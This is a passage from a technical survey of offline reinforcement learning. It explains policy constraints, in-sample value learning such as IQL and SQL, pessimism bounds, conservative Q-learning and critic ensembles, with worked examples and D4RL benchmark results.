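Dong and colleagues use a diffusion policy and add η(Q_β − Q) to the critic's Bellman target, where Q_β estimates the behaviour policy's value function. This pulls the critic's estimates towards values that the logged data support more directly. They report that the combined method outperformed earlier methods on several groups of D4RL tasks.

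Even a small η can have a large effect, because bootstrapping repeats the correction at every step. Suppose the values of the learned policy and the behaviour policy differ by the same amount everywhere. At γ = 0.99, setting η to 0.01 puts the critic's estimate halfway between them, and setting it to 0.1 puts the estimate 91% of the way to the behaviour policy's value. The correction reduces overestimation, but it also hides much of any real improvement over the behaviour policy.

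### How strong the constraint should be

The main objection to all these methods is that a strong constraint makes the policy copy poor behaviour in the log, while a weak one permits overestimation. The right strength depends on both the log and the critic. The earlier maze test with layer normalisation showed that stabilising the critic can make a weaker constraint safe.

Tuning the strength for each dataset can make a big difference, as Chen and Chen's results show. Their method, MCRQ, starts from TD3+BC and changes the critic's target. Leaving out details of how it combines two critics, the new target is

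(1 − vγ) × Bellman target + vγQ(s,π(s)) − γω(π(s) − a)²

The middle term pulls the target towards the critic's current estimate for the policy's own action at s. Chen and Chen call this mildly conservative because it can correct targets that are too low as well as too high. But that estimate, Q(s,π(s)), may itself be an extrapolation, so it isn't independent evidence. Chen and Chen's bounds on the critic's error require v to be below about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, but their experiments used v from 0.1 to 0.3 whenever this term was active.

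MCRQ had the highest average normalised score of 12 methods on 15 D4RL datasets, with v, ω and α set separately for each dataset. On HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy and Hopper data from random behaviour, v and ω were both zero, which reduces MCRQ to TD3+BC with α raised from 2.5 to 25 and 20, respectively. MCRQ scored 1 on both datasets, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, while ordinary TD3+BC scored 0.34 and 0.22. Since a higher α weakens imitation, weaker imitation is enough to explain these gains. On expert HalfCheetah data, however, performance became much worse at α = 10 or above, so the best imitation strength can differ by a factor of ten between logs from the same robot.

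Tuning is easy on a benchmark because a simulator can test each policy. Tarasov and colleagues estimated that one randomly chosen ReBRAC setting would average 62.0 on locomotion, while the best of five would average 74.8 and the best of ten 75.6. A few trials can therefore be enough. If no trials are possible, practitioners have to choose a setting using offline policy evaluation, which is often inaccurate.

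In theory, a support constraint should need less of this compromise, but it requires an estimate of the support. SPOT, a 2022 method, trains a generative model on the log and penalises actions to which the model assigns low probability. Tarasov and colleagues list its scores at the end of offline training, in a comparison of how methods then learn online. SPOT averaged 52.9 on AntMaze, compared with 46.4 for TD3+BC and 75.7 for ReBRAC. On four robot-hand datasets it averaged only 2.4, compared with 22.1 for TD3+BC and 24.0 for ReBRAC. SPOT's scores came from an earlier study, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't show a consistent advantage for support constraints.

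The constraint can also vary between states, so that the policy can depart from poor logged actions while still copying good ones. PAR, described earlier, does this with weighted replacement actions, and its gain over TD3+BC depended on the weights. This is fairly good evidence for state-dependent weights, although PAR's weights still needed tuning.

In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the constraint from the data during training. They start from the ratio ζ of how often the learned policy would encounter a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the log. An f-divergence applies a penalty function to this ratio and averages the result over the log. The function affects how strongly the method discourages rare pairs. At ζ = 10, the χ² penalty, ½(ζ − 1)², is 40.5, while the KL penalty,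 ζ ln ζ − ζ + 1, is about 14.

Their flexible version joins two penalty functions at a threshold and gives each its own strength. The strengths depend on c, the cosine similarity between the action probabilities of a policy trained to imitate the log and the exponentials of the critic's estimated advantages. The strength is 1/c above the threshold and 1/(1−c) below it. When c falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the strength above the threshold rises from 1.25 to 5, so the constraint on choosing rare pairs tightens as the critic's advantage estimates differ more from the logged behaviour.

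Wang and colleagues tested this on logs that mixed 2, 4 or 10 policies of different skill, with no random noise in their actions. The clearest comparison is with OptiDICE, an existing method that estimates these ratios, because the original and flexible versions used the same basic penalty functions on the locomotion tasks. The flexible version raised the average score over 12 locomotion datasets from 78.0 to 88.2. The score rose from 15.9 to 47.0 on HalfCheetah data from four policies but fell from 45.2 to 40.8 on Hopper data from two.

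The choice of penalty functions still mattered. In a version similar to IQL, using KL on both sides of the threshold gave the best score on Hopper data from four policies, but training diverged on Walker2d.

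## Learning values only from logged actions

Even under a policy constraint, the next action in the Bellman target comes from the learned policy. In-sample learning takes that action from the dataset instead, so training never evaluates the critic on unsupported actions. The critic can still overestimate the values of logged actions.

### One round of improvement

The simplest in-sample method is offline SARSA, which uses the logged next action in the target and so estimates the behaviour policy's values. It kept the critic's features stable in the Atari experiment described earlier.

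Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, train this critic to convergence, use it once to improve on the behaviour policy, and stop. ("One-step" here counts policy improvements, while elsewhere it refers to the length of a backup.) They compared this with a multi-step version, which evaluates and improves the policy several times, and an iterative version, which alternates small updates to the critic and the actor. All three had the same KL penalty for departing from the logged behaviour:

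| D4RL data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, partly trained and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

To explain why more rounds of policy improvement can make a policy worse, Brandfonbrener and colleagues treat the critic's error at each state-action pair as an extra reward, ε(s,a). If ε depends mainly on the data, it stays much the same from one round to the next. Each new policy therefore favours the pairs where ε is high, and these errors add up along its trajectories. As a check, the researchers trained new critics on separate data from the same behaviour policy. Those critics did not have the same upward bias, although their squared errors grew as the policy moved away from the logged data.

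Repeated improvement did better than the one-step method on random HalfCheetah data, where coverage is broad and the behaviour policy's values are a poor guide to good behaviour. But mixing in a surprisingly small amount of data from the partly trained policy was enough for the one-step method to do better.

### What a single improvement misses

In the earlier two-action example, A gives a reward of 10 only if a good second action follows, which the behaviour policy picks 10% of the time, and B gives a certain 5. Like the two-step target, offline SARSA values A at 1, so the improved policy chooses B. The improved policy would choose the good second action after A, but the value of A is still based on the old behaviour. A second round of evaluation would raise that value to 10.

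The same thing happens whenever a good route has to be pieced together from parts of several trajectories. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) illustrates this with a small U-shaped maze. The log contained one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random actions. The one-step critic's values fell too quickly with distance from the goal because most logged trajectories wandered instead of heading there, and the resulting policy was poor.

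On the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, a one-step method scored between 0 and 0.3, while Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning (IQL) scored between 39.6 and 71.2. On nine locomotion datasets, which contain many nearly optimal trajectories, their total scores were almost the same, at 684.6 for the one-step method and 692.4 for IQL.

### Implicit Q-learning

IQL keeps the logged actions but replaces the average over them with something closer to a maximum. It trains a second function, V(s), to estimate the value of the better logged actions in each state. There are three updates:

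1. Fit V by minimising |τ − 1(u<0)| × u² over the log, where u = Q(s,a) − V(s). The indicator 1(u<0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Fit Q by minimising (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².
3. Train the policy to maximise exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) × log π(a|s) over the log.

Update 1 is expectile regression. It multiplies the squared error by τ when the logged action's value is above V and by 1−τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, V is the ordinary average, and the method reduces to offline SARSA. At τ = 0.9, errors on actions valued above V count nine times as much as errors on actions valued below it.

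Suppose a state has two equally frequent logged actions, worth 0 and 1. For V between them, the average loss is

½[τ(1−V)² + (1−τ)V²]

Its derivative is −τ(1−V) + (1−τ)V, which simplifies to V − τ. The minimum is therefore at V = τ, so τ = 0.9 gives a value of 0.9.

When the good action has frequency p, the same calculation gives V = pτ/(pτ + (1−p)(1−τ)):

| Frequency of the good action | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
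|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

In the example with A and B, the good second action makes up 10% of the logged actions in its state. With τ = 0.9, V at that state is 5, so A and B tie. With τ = 0.95, V is 6.8, so A ranks above B.

Shortfalls also add up over time steps. Suppose every state offers two equally common actions that earn 0 and 1 and lead to the same next state. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is worth 100 and the behaviour policy is worth 50. IQL with τ = 0.9 learns a value of 90.

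### As τ approaches 1

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ rises, V never falls and approaches the value of the best policy that uses only supported actions. The proof assumes an exact solution at every step. In practice, when τ = 0.99, estimates above V get 99 times the weight of estimates below it, so V depends mostly on the few highest estimates, including any that are high by mistake.

The IQL experiments used τ = 0.9 for AntMaze, where joining trajectories matters most, and 0.7 for locomotion. An ablation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%. Leaving out reward normalisation cut it by 17.2%, so other settings need care too. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still describes choosing τ as a key difficulty when no trials in the environment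 are possible.

In *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the gap between theory and practice. They show that in-sample learning can arise from a penalty on departing from the behaviour policy, and they interpret τ as controlling the strength of that penalty. A lower τ would then protect against errors in Q while sacrificing some optimality.

### Lucky transitions

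The targets r + γQ(s′,a′) vary with both the logged next action and the state that the environment moves to. This variation is a problem for the simpler method of dropping V and applying the expectile loss directly to those targets.

Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, with equal probability, while a safe action is always worth 0.8. Without discounting, expectile regression on the targets with τ = 0.9 values the gamble at 0.9, so the learner prefers it to the safe action even though its true value is only 0.5. The estimate is too high because it gives more weight to the high targets, which came from luck that the agent can't control.

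IQL avoids this by using two separate updates. Update 2 fits Q with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over the next states and gives the gamble a value of 0.5. The expectile in update 1 is then taken only over the values of the actions, 0.5 and 0.8.

The separate V removes the bias toward lucky outcomes from the loss function, but the Q network still has to average outcomes by generalising across similar transitions. In a continuous task, the log may contain each state-action pair only once, and a flexible network can fit that single outcome. A lucky transition then gives its action a high Q, and the expectile raises V as if the action were good.

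### Exponential and sparse weighting

Other methods keep the overall structure of IQL and change how V weights the logged actions. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, use the loss

exp((Q−V)/α) − (Q−V)/α − 1

which is lowest, on average, at V = α log E[exp(Q/α)]. This is a soft maximum over the logged actions. In the example with values of 0 and 1, V is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.93 at α = 0.1. A very large α gives the plain average.

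With the same settings for all tasks in a group, their method averaged 67.0 on three Kitchen datasets, in which a robot arm does household tasks, compared with 53.3 for IQL. On AntMaze, its total was only slightly higher than IQL's, at 386 compared with 378. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised its total to 421.

The exponential makes training unstable. At α = 1, the slope of the loss is about 485 million when Q exceeds V by 20. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exponential with the first few terms of its power series. Stopping at the eighth power cuts that slope to about 380,000. Stopping at the second gives the ordinary squared loss, and therefore offline SARSA. The number of terms controls a trade-off between stability and optimality, much as τ does. In tests with fresh data, training with the truncated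 loss worked at small values of α where the original often failed. The truncated loss also improved scores on several offline tasks.

Xu and colleagues derive the same exponential loss, and also a sparse one that ignores sufficiently bad actions. Their sparse method, SQL, gives each logged action the weight

max(1 + (Q−V)/(2α), 0)

and chooses V so that the weights average 1. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, with α = 0.1, V is 0.8. The good action has a weight of 2 and the bad one has a weight of 0.

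If the bad action were worth −100, SQL's V would still be 0.8, but IQL's expectile at τ = 0.9 would fall from 0.9 to −9.1 because a squared loss gives extreme values so much influence. This matters in logs with much poor behaviour. Xu and colleagues mixed expert and random data and found that IQL's performance fell sharply as the expert share dropped from 30% to 1%. On Walker2d, SQL and the exponential version scored close to 100 with only 5% expert data.

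Another experiment removed AntMaze transitions near the goal to compare SQL with CQL, which uses a similar penalty but estimates values for the policy's actions. In the hardest large-maze test, CQL's score fell from 38.4 to 0, while SQL's fell from 50.2 to 34.2.

Two other methods also use in-sample targets. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies a softmax only to supported actions. This softmax remains a contraction and approaches the in-sample maximum as its temperature falls. *In-Sample Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2023) instead evaluates the policy being trained, using only the target values of logged actions.

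### Overestimation without unseen actions

Value estimates can be wrong even when training avoids unseen actions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *ACTIVE* that the state-value function V can overfit early errors in the action-value function Q and pass them on through bootstrapping, which leads to catastrophic overestimation.

The expectile of a single number is that number, whatever τ is. If the log contains only one action at a state and V is flexible enough, V matches Q there. An early error of +8 in Q then becomes an error of +8 in V and, with a discount factor of 0.99, adds 7.92 to the target for the preceding state-action pair. A high τ makes this worse when V generalises across neighbouring states, because the states with overestimated Q-values get most of the weight.

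On the smallest AntMaze maze, SQL's critic diverged at α = 0.1 when the V network had neither dropout nor layer normalisation. The official code includes both, but the critic could still diverge.

ACTIVE trains several V networks independently and uses the lowest in the target:

y = r + γ min Vᵢ(s′)

If the estimates from six networks are roughly normally distributed, their minimum is about 1.3 standard deviations below their average, so states where the estimates differ get lower values. IQL trained stably with six networks at τ = 0.99 on a maze dataset where a single network did badly. Chen and colleagues also prove that the ensemble reduces the contribution of the initial error, but the proof assumes the policy implied by V stays fixed throughout training, which isn't true of IQL.

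The full method also changes how the policy is trained. These are average scores, with IQL and SQL rerun by the same researchers:

| Method | Nine locomotion tasks | Six AntMaze tasks | Three Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 76.5 | 65.3 | 57.9 |
| ACTIVE with IQL's loss | 83.1 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| SQL | 77.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| ACTIVE with SQL's loss | 86.0 | 62.4 | 71.1 |

The ensemble accounts for most of the AntMaze gain, while the change to policy training matters more for locomotion. A million updates took 26 minutes, compared with 22 using IQL's loss.

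The AntMaze result for SQL is less convincing than it looks, because SQL's originally published scores average 70.7 on these tasks, higher than ACTIVE's 62.4. On one small-maze dataset, ACTIVE with SQL's loss scored 43.8, below the 49.6 from the rerun of SQL, and its results varied widely between seeds.

### Unsupported actions can return at deployment

IQL's third update, advantage-weighted regression, trains a policy to act on the in-sample critic's values. The policy imitates logged actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)), so actions with a higher advantage, Q − V, count more. If a bad action has a Q-value of 0 and a good one has a Q-value of 1, then with β = 3 the good action gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of the bad one. If the two are equally common in the log, the policy takes the good one about 95% of the time. A β of 0 gives plain imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues used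 3 for locomotion and 10 for AntMaze, and capped the weights at 100.

This policy differs slightly from the one whose value V represents. Under expectile regression, V equals the average value of a policy that weights actions valued above V by τ and those valued below it by 1−τ. In the example, that policy takes the good action 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that IQL's two settings, τ and β, therefore impose different kinds of regularisation that may not match.

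Weighting logged actions also does not ensure that the policy produces logged actions. IQL's policy is Gaussian, so in the earlier example of trips that steer left or right around an obstacle, it can still drive straight ahead. Critic overestimation does not cause this error, because training never evaluates the critic on that action.

Choosing the action with the highest Q is riskier. Gulcehre and colleagues train with offline SARSA and then act greedily, which compares the logged actions with others whose values come purely from extrapolation. To make this safer, they add a ranking penalty during training:

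Σ max(Q(s,aᵢ) − Q(s,a) + ν, 0)²

Here a is the logged action, the sum runs over all the other actions aᵢ, and ν is a margin. If the logged action has a value of 5, another action has an estimated value of 7, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 9. The penalty is weighted more heavily for transitions from successful episodes because it would otherwise favour whatever the behaviour policy did most often.

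Because IQL's critic doesn't depend on the policy, researchers can study policy extraction separately. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) refined an extracted policy in several stages, anchoring each new policy to the previous one instead of to the log. Extra stages helped on one Hopper dataset from a replay buffer. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single stage did well at a setting where performance collapsed with more stages. The value training was the same in each case, so the collapse came from extraction.

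Chen and colleagues suggest that critics trained in-sample may generalise only close to the logged actions, and that larger improvements may require training on other actions as well. In *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They train the critic with ordinary Bellman updates for logged actions and use the in-sample expectile value to restrain its estimates for unsupported ones. They report significant gains over existing methods on a range of D4RL tasks.

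## Lowering value estimates where the data are thin

In-sample learning keeps unsupported actions out of the critic's training. Pessimistic methods let the critic evaluate these actions but lower its estimates of their value, which makes the policy less likely to choose them. The policy can still choose a rarely logged action if its estimated value remains high after the reduction.

### Why a lower bound is safer

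A log might record many tries at a single decision with rewards of 0 or 1. One good action gives a reward of 1 on 80% of tries and appears in the log 1,000 times. Ten poor actions each give a reward of 1 on 20% of tries and appear once each. Every logged average is an unbiased estimate of its action's value, but there is an 89% chance that at least one poor action got a reward of 1 on its only try. Its average is then 1, higher than the good action's, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average chooses a poor one.

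Subtracting 1/√n from each action's average, where n is the number of records for that action, lowers the good action from about 0.80 to 0.77 and the poor ones to 0 or below, so the learner picks the good action. The penalty would also make it reject an excellent action that appears only once in the log.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to decisions over many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of an episode and subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from each estimated Bellman update. The guarantee requires that, with high probability,

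|T̂V(s,a) − TV(s,a)| ≤ Γ(s,a) at every state-action pair

V is the algorithm's value estimate for the next step, TV is the exact Bellman update, and T̂V is the update estimated from the log. Exploration algorithms often add a bonus of this kind to encourage the agent to try uncertain actions, whereas the algorithm here subtracts it.

The proof follows the quantity ι = TV − Q, where Q = T̂V − Γ is the penalised estimate. Since T̂V is within Γ of TV, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. For a policy π that picks the action with the highest Q, the loss of return compared with the optimal policy π* satisfies

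loss ≤ Σ E_π*[ι(s,a)] − Σ E_π[ι(s,a)]

with both sums over the steps of an episode. Without the penalty, ι is negative wherever Q is too high. The learned policy seeks out those actions, so subtracting its sum increases the loss. With the penalty, ι is never negative, and subtracting the learned policy's sum can only help. This leaves

loss ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γ(s,a)]

The learned policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a discounted version of this bound, which weights the penalty t steps ahead by γᵗ. If γ = 0.99 and the penalty is 0.1 at every step, the loss is at most 20.

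The 2019 concentrability bound required a log that covers every state the allowed policies might reach. This bound depends only on coverage of the optimal policy's path, so poor data elsewhere do not weaken it. If the log misses that path, Γ is large there and the bound is weak. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the error caused by poor coverage of that path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their method is optimal up to factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length.

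For tables, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper version whose penalty depends on how random the outcomes are. Each pair adds to the main part of the bound in proportion to

d*(s,a)/√d(s,a) × √Var

where d* is how often the optimal policy visits the pair, d is how often the log does, and Var is the variance of the reward plus the next state's value. If the optimal policy visits a pair 10% of the time, the first factor is 0.32 when the log visits it equally often and 3.2 when the log visits it 0.1% of the time.

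All of this depends on a valid Γ, and nobody has a reliable way to compute one for an ordinary neural critic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoids estimating Γ, while ensemble methods approximate it with the disagreement among several critics.

### How conservative Q-learning works

CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

α(E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)]) + ½E[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

Here y is the Bellman target, μ is a distribution over actions the learned policy might favour, and β is the distribution of logged actions. Minimising the loss lowers the values of actions under μ and, because the average over β has a minus sign, raises the values of logged actions. The squared error keeps both near their targets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy, because the logged actions provide the average over β.

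For a table, the effect on each action has a simple formula. In a given state, the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(s,a) is proportional to

α(μ − β) + β(Q − y)

where μ and β are now the two probabilities of that action. Setting this to zero gives

Q = y − α(μ/β − 1)

Suppose a state has two actions and α = 0.5. If one action appears 10% of the time in the data and the learned policy chooses it 90% of the time, its estimated value falls by 0.5 × (0.9/0.1 − 1) = 4. The other action appears 90% of the time and the policy chooses it 10% of the time, so its estimated value rises by 0.44. The average estimate falls by 3.56 under the learned policy and doesn't change under the behaviour policy.

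The most common version of CQL replaces the average over μ with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a soft maximum that concentrates the penalty on actions with high current estimates. In the earlier worked example, the target network's estimates were 60 for the actor's choice and 52 for the logged action. With estimates like these, 99.97% of the downward push falls on the actor's choice.

With continuous actions, the soft maximum has to be estimated from sampled actions, and the estimate is noisy when an action has many components. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that weights actions by the previous policy. It scored higher than the soft-maximum version on a robot-hand task with human demonstrations (55.8 against 37.5) but much lower on a medium-sized AntMaze task (4.6 against 61.2).

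### What the CQL theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler loss that only pushes values down. The tabular update is then Q = y − αμ/β, so no action's value exceeds its target y. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the resulting critic doesn't overestimate the value of any action in the logged states. Without sampling error, any positive α is enough.

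The theorem requires that μ choose only actions that the log contains in that state, because the formula divides by β, which is zero for any other action. This excludes almost every action when actions are continuous. In a table, no TD error would oppose the penalty on an out-of-sample action, and the estimate would fall without limit. A neural network shares parameters between actions, which usually limits the fall, but the size of the reduction then depends on how the network generalises.

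Theorem 3.2 covers the full loss when μ is the learned policy. It guarantees a lower bound only on the policy's average value in each logged state. Individual actions can still be overestimated, like the one whose value rose by 0.44. In each round, the policy's average falls by

α Σ (π − β)²/β

where the sum is a χ² divergence and π is the learned policy's probability of each action. It is zero only when the two policies match.

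The α needed to outweigh sampling error is inversely proportional to this divergence. In the example, the divergence is 7.11. If the policy chose each action half the time and the actions made up 60% and 40% of the log, the divergence would be 0.042, and α would have to be about 170 times larger. So when the log is small, the theorem gives little protection to a policy that is close to the data.

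Both theorems apply to evaluating a fixed policy. A further result covers a policy that is still learning, but it holds only if the policy changes slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic. They extended the theory to linear critics and some very wide networks, but left ordinary deep networks to future work.

They also measured the critic's bias on three Hopper logs. The numbers below are the predicted average value minus the true one:

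| Method | Partly trained policy | Its replay buffer | Partly trained and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7 | −11 | −43 |
| CQL, downward push only | −157 | −23 | −151 |
| Minimum of 2 critics | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |
| Minimum of 20 critics | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| BEAR | 4 | 1,399 | 66 |

CQL was the only approach that avoided overestimation on all three logs, and its full loss was much less pessimistic than the simpler one. (Three logs from one simulated robot are a small sample, though.)

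A second measurement suggests why constraining the policy may not be enough. The researchers compared the critic's highest value among randomly chosen actions with its value for the logged action. On expert Hopper data, BEAR's critic assigned a higher value to the top random action than to the logged one. The gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL's critic generally assigned the top random action a lower value than the logged one.

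### Too much pessimism

Bootstrapping adds up the reductions from successive states. If every state had the mismatch in the two-action example, the policy's estimated value would fall by 3.56/(1 − 0.99) = 356, more than three times the largest possible return for rewards between 0 and 1. In practice, the policy would move closer to the data long before the total became that large.

Kumar and colleagues prove that maximising CQL's value estimates is equivalent to maximising the return implied by the logged data, minus a penalty on the policy's χ² divergence from that data. CQL therefore works partly as a policy constraint, and it has the same weakness as other policy constraints when good actions are rare. For a policy that always takes one action, the divergence is 9 if that action makes up 10% of the data and 99 if it makes up 1%.

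In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) tested this on mixtures of random and expert data from Walker2d and HalfCheetah. CQL had done well on such mixtures in the original experiments, with scores above 90 where BEAR scored below 25. But its performance declined as the random share rose from 50% to 90%, even though the log still contained 100,000 expert transitions at 90%.

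Their remedy gives the logged actions' term in the loss a weight of 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) is the χ² divergence or a chosen threshold, whichever is smaller. In the tabular formula, this adds αδ(s) to the value of every action in the state. The actions keep their ranking within the state, but earlier actions that lead to it get higher values. With a threshold of 2, the average reduction in the two-action example shrinks from 3.56 to 2.56. If the divergence is below the threshold, this reduction disappears, leaving no margin for sampling error. The full method also groups similar transitions and samples more often from rare groups, which addresses the shortage of good examples more directly.

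Another way to soften CQL is to exempt actions that the data support from its penalty. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to estimate how likely each sampled action is under the logged behaviour, then exempts the most likely ones. This raised CQL's average score on 15 locomotion datasets from 66.7 to 75.9, which suggests that ordinary CQL also lowers the values of well-supported actions.

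Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ), from 2022, instead trains the critic towards moderately low target values for unsupported actions. Its results have been hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 64.3 with MCQ on HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) reports 12.5 on the same data. A gap that large probably reflects differences in implementation or settings.

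Multi-step targets, as in CPQL, can also make the exact strength of the penalty matter less. Calibrated versions of CQL limit how low the value estimates can fall for agents that will later train online.

### Why critics disagree away from the data

An ensemble is a set of critics that start with different random parameters. Training makes their estimates more similar for logged actions. For other actions, the estimates depend more on each critic's starting parameters and the course of its training, so they tend to differ.

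Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with ten networks fitted to 60 points in a plane. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions was low near the points and rose smoothly with distance. They also connect the spread to the theory of Jin and colleagues. For a linear critic, a valid penalty is

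Γ(s,a) = c√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ is the pair's feature vector, c is a suitable constant, and Λ adds up the products of the logged feature vectors plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. For a table, this becomes c/√(n + λ), where n is the number of records, so four times as many records roughly halve the penalty. Bai and colleagues show that, in the linear case, the spread of an ensemble estimates the same quantity. A deep ensemble has no such guarantee.

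### How many critics the minimum needs

Taking the minimum of N critics is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of their spread from the mean. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the average gap is:

| Critics | Standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

Going from 10 critics to 500 therefore only doubles the penalty. SAC-N, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, is soft actor-critic with the minimum of N critics and no other offline correction. It worked well with 10 or 20 critics on some tasks but needed as many as 500 on Hopper. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that the minimum of 20 critics was still far too high on Hopper data.

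Many critics are therefore needed when their estimates are too similar near the logged actions. Suppose two critics both value a logged torque at 52, and both estimates rise by 20 per unit of torque. At a torque 0.4 higher, both give 60, so taking the minimum doesn't reduce any overestimation. If one critic's estimate instead fell by 20 per unit, the minimum would be 44.

An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, encourages such differences by penalising critics when their slopes with respect to the action point in similar directions at logged pairs. The critics can still agree on the logged actions, but their estimates diverge faster as the action moves away from them. EDAC reduced the number of critics used for Hopper from 500 to 50, which is still many. Wang and colleagues cite the large ensembles that some datasets require as a remaining drawback.

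### Shared targets can hide uncertainty

The spread of an ensemble's estimates also depends on how the Bellman targets are computed. Suppose two critics value the policy's next action at 50 and 70, the reward is 1, and γ = 0.99. If each critic uses its own estimate, their targets are 50.5 and 70.3, so the disagreement carries over to the preceding action. If both use the lower estimate, both targets are 50.5, and once the critics fit that target, they agree on the preceding action even though the next action's value is still uncertain. If the next action's true value is 30, both critics overestimate the preceding action, and the error can't be detected from their spread.

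In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour and colleagues show that training critics on shared pessimistic targets can produce estimates that are in effect optimistic. They recommend computing each critic's targets from its own estimates and applying the lower bound only when training the policy.

Subtracting a penalty in every target can also lower the value estimates too much. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring discounting, the total error has a standard deviation of 10, but subtracting one standard deviation at every step lowers the value by 100. Independent targets let some of these errors cancel before the method applies a penalty.

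### Penalising sampled actions

Penalising the targets of logged transitions affects unsupported actions only indirectly. Bai and colleagues found that this wasn't enough, so their method, PBRL, also trains on actions sampled from the current policy at logged states. The log has no outcomes for these actions, so each critic's target is its own estimate minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation:

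Q_k(s,a) − c × (standard deviation at (s,a))

If the standard deviation of the critics' estimates is 4 and c = 1, each critic's target is 4 below its own estimate. All the targets drop by the same amount, so the critics still disagree and the next update lowers their estimates again. If the estimates were stored in a table, they would keep falling until they reached zero, the minimum that Bai and colleagues set for these targets. In a neural network, training on the logged transitions keeps nearby estimates from falling this way. Bai and colleagues start with a large c and reduce it during training because the standard deviation is unreliable at first.

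PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3+BC. Adding a fixed random network to each critic, which makes the critics more diverse, raised PBRL's average to 76.7. Six critics were enough for reasonable performance. Replacing the sampled actions with ℓ2 regularisation, spectral normalisation or low initial values didn't work. Setting the target to zero for every sampled action was too pessimistic.

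On Walker2d, the spread was smallest for logged actions, slightly larger for logged actions with a little noise added, and large for random actions. The spread therefore measured distance from the data in that test, but this doesn't show that the value estimates were accurate.

### Recent methods and their measured bias

Wang and colleagues, whose generative model exempts supported actions, combine it with an ensemble in a method called DURL. It keeps PBRL's two penalties but learns their strengths during training. The strength for sampled actions, ω, has the loss

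ω × E[|target − estimate|]

The target is the estimate minus ω times the spread, so the gap between the estimate and the target is proportional to ω. Minimising this loss can only reduce a positive ω. The learned ω therefore behaves much like PBRL's decreasing schedule, and its starting value still matters. On one Walker2d dataset, a starting value of 5 gave the best results and 3 the worst.

DURL averaged 84.5 on the 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 75.0 for PBRL. On 100 Hopper samples, DURL's value estimates were also closer than PBRL's or MCQ's to the reference values, which came from the critic of a SAC agent trained online. But that agent had a different policy, and its critic had errors of its own. The reported differences are also absolute, so they don't show which methods overestimate.

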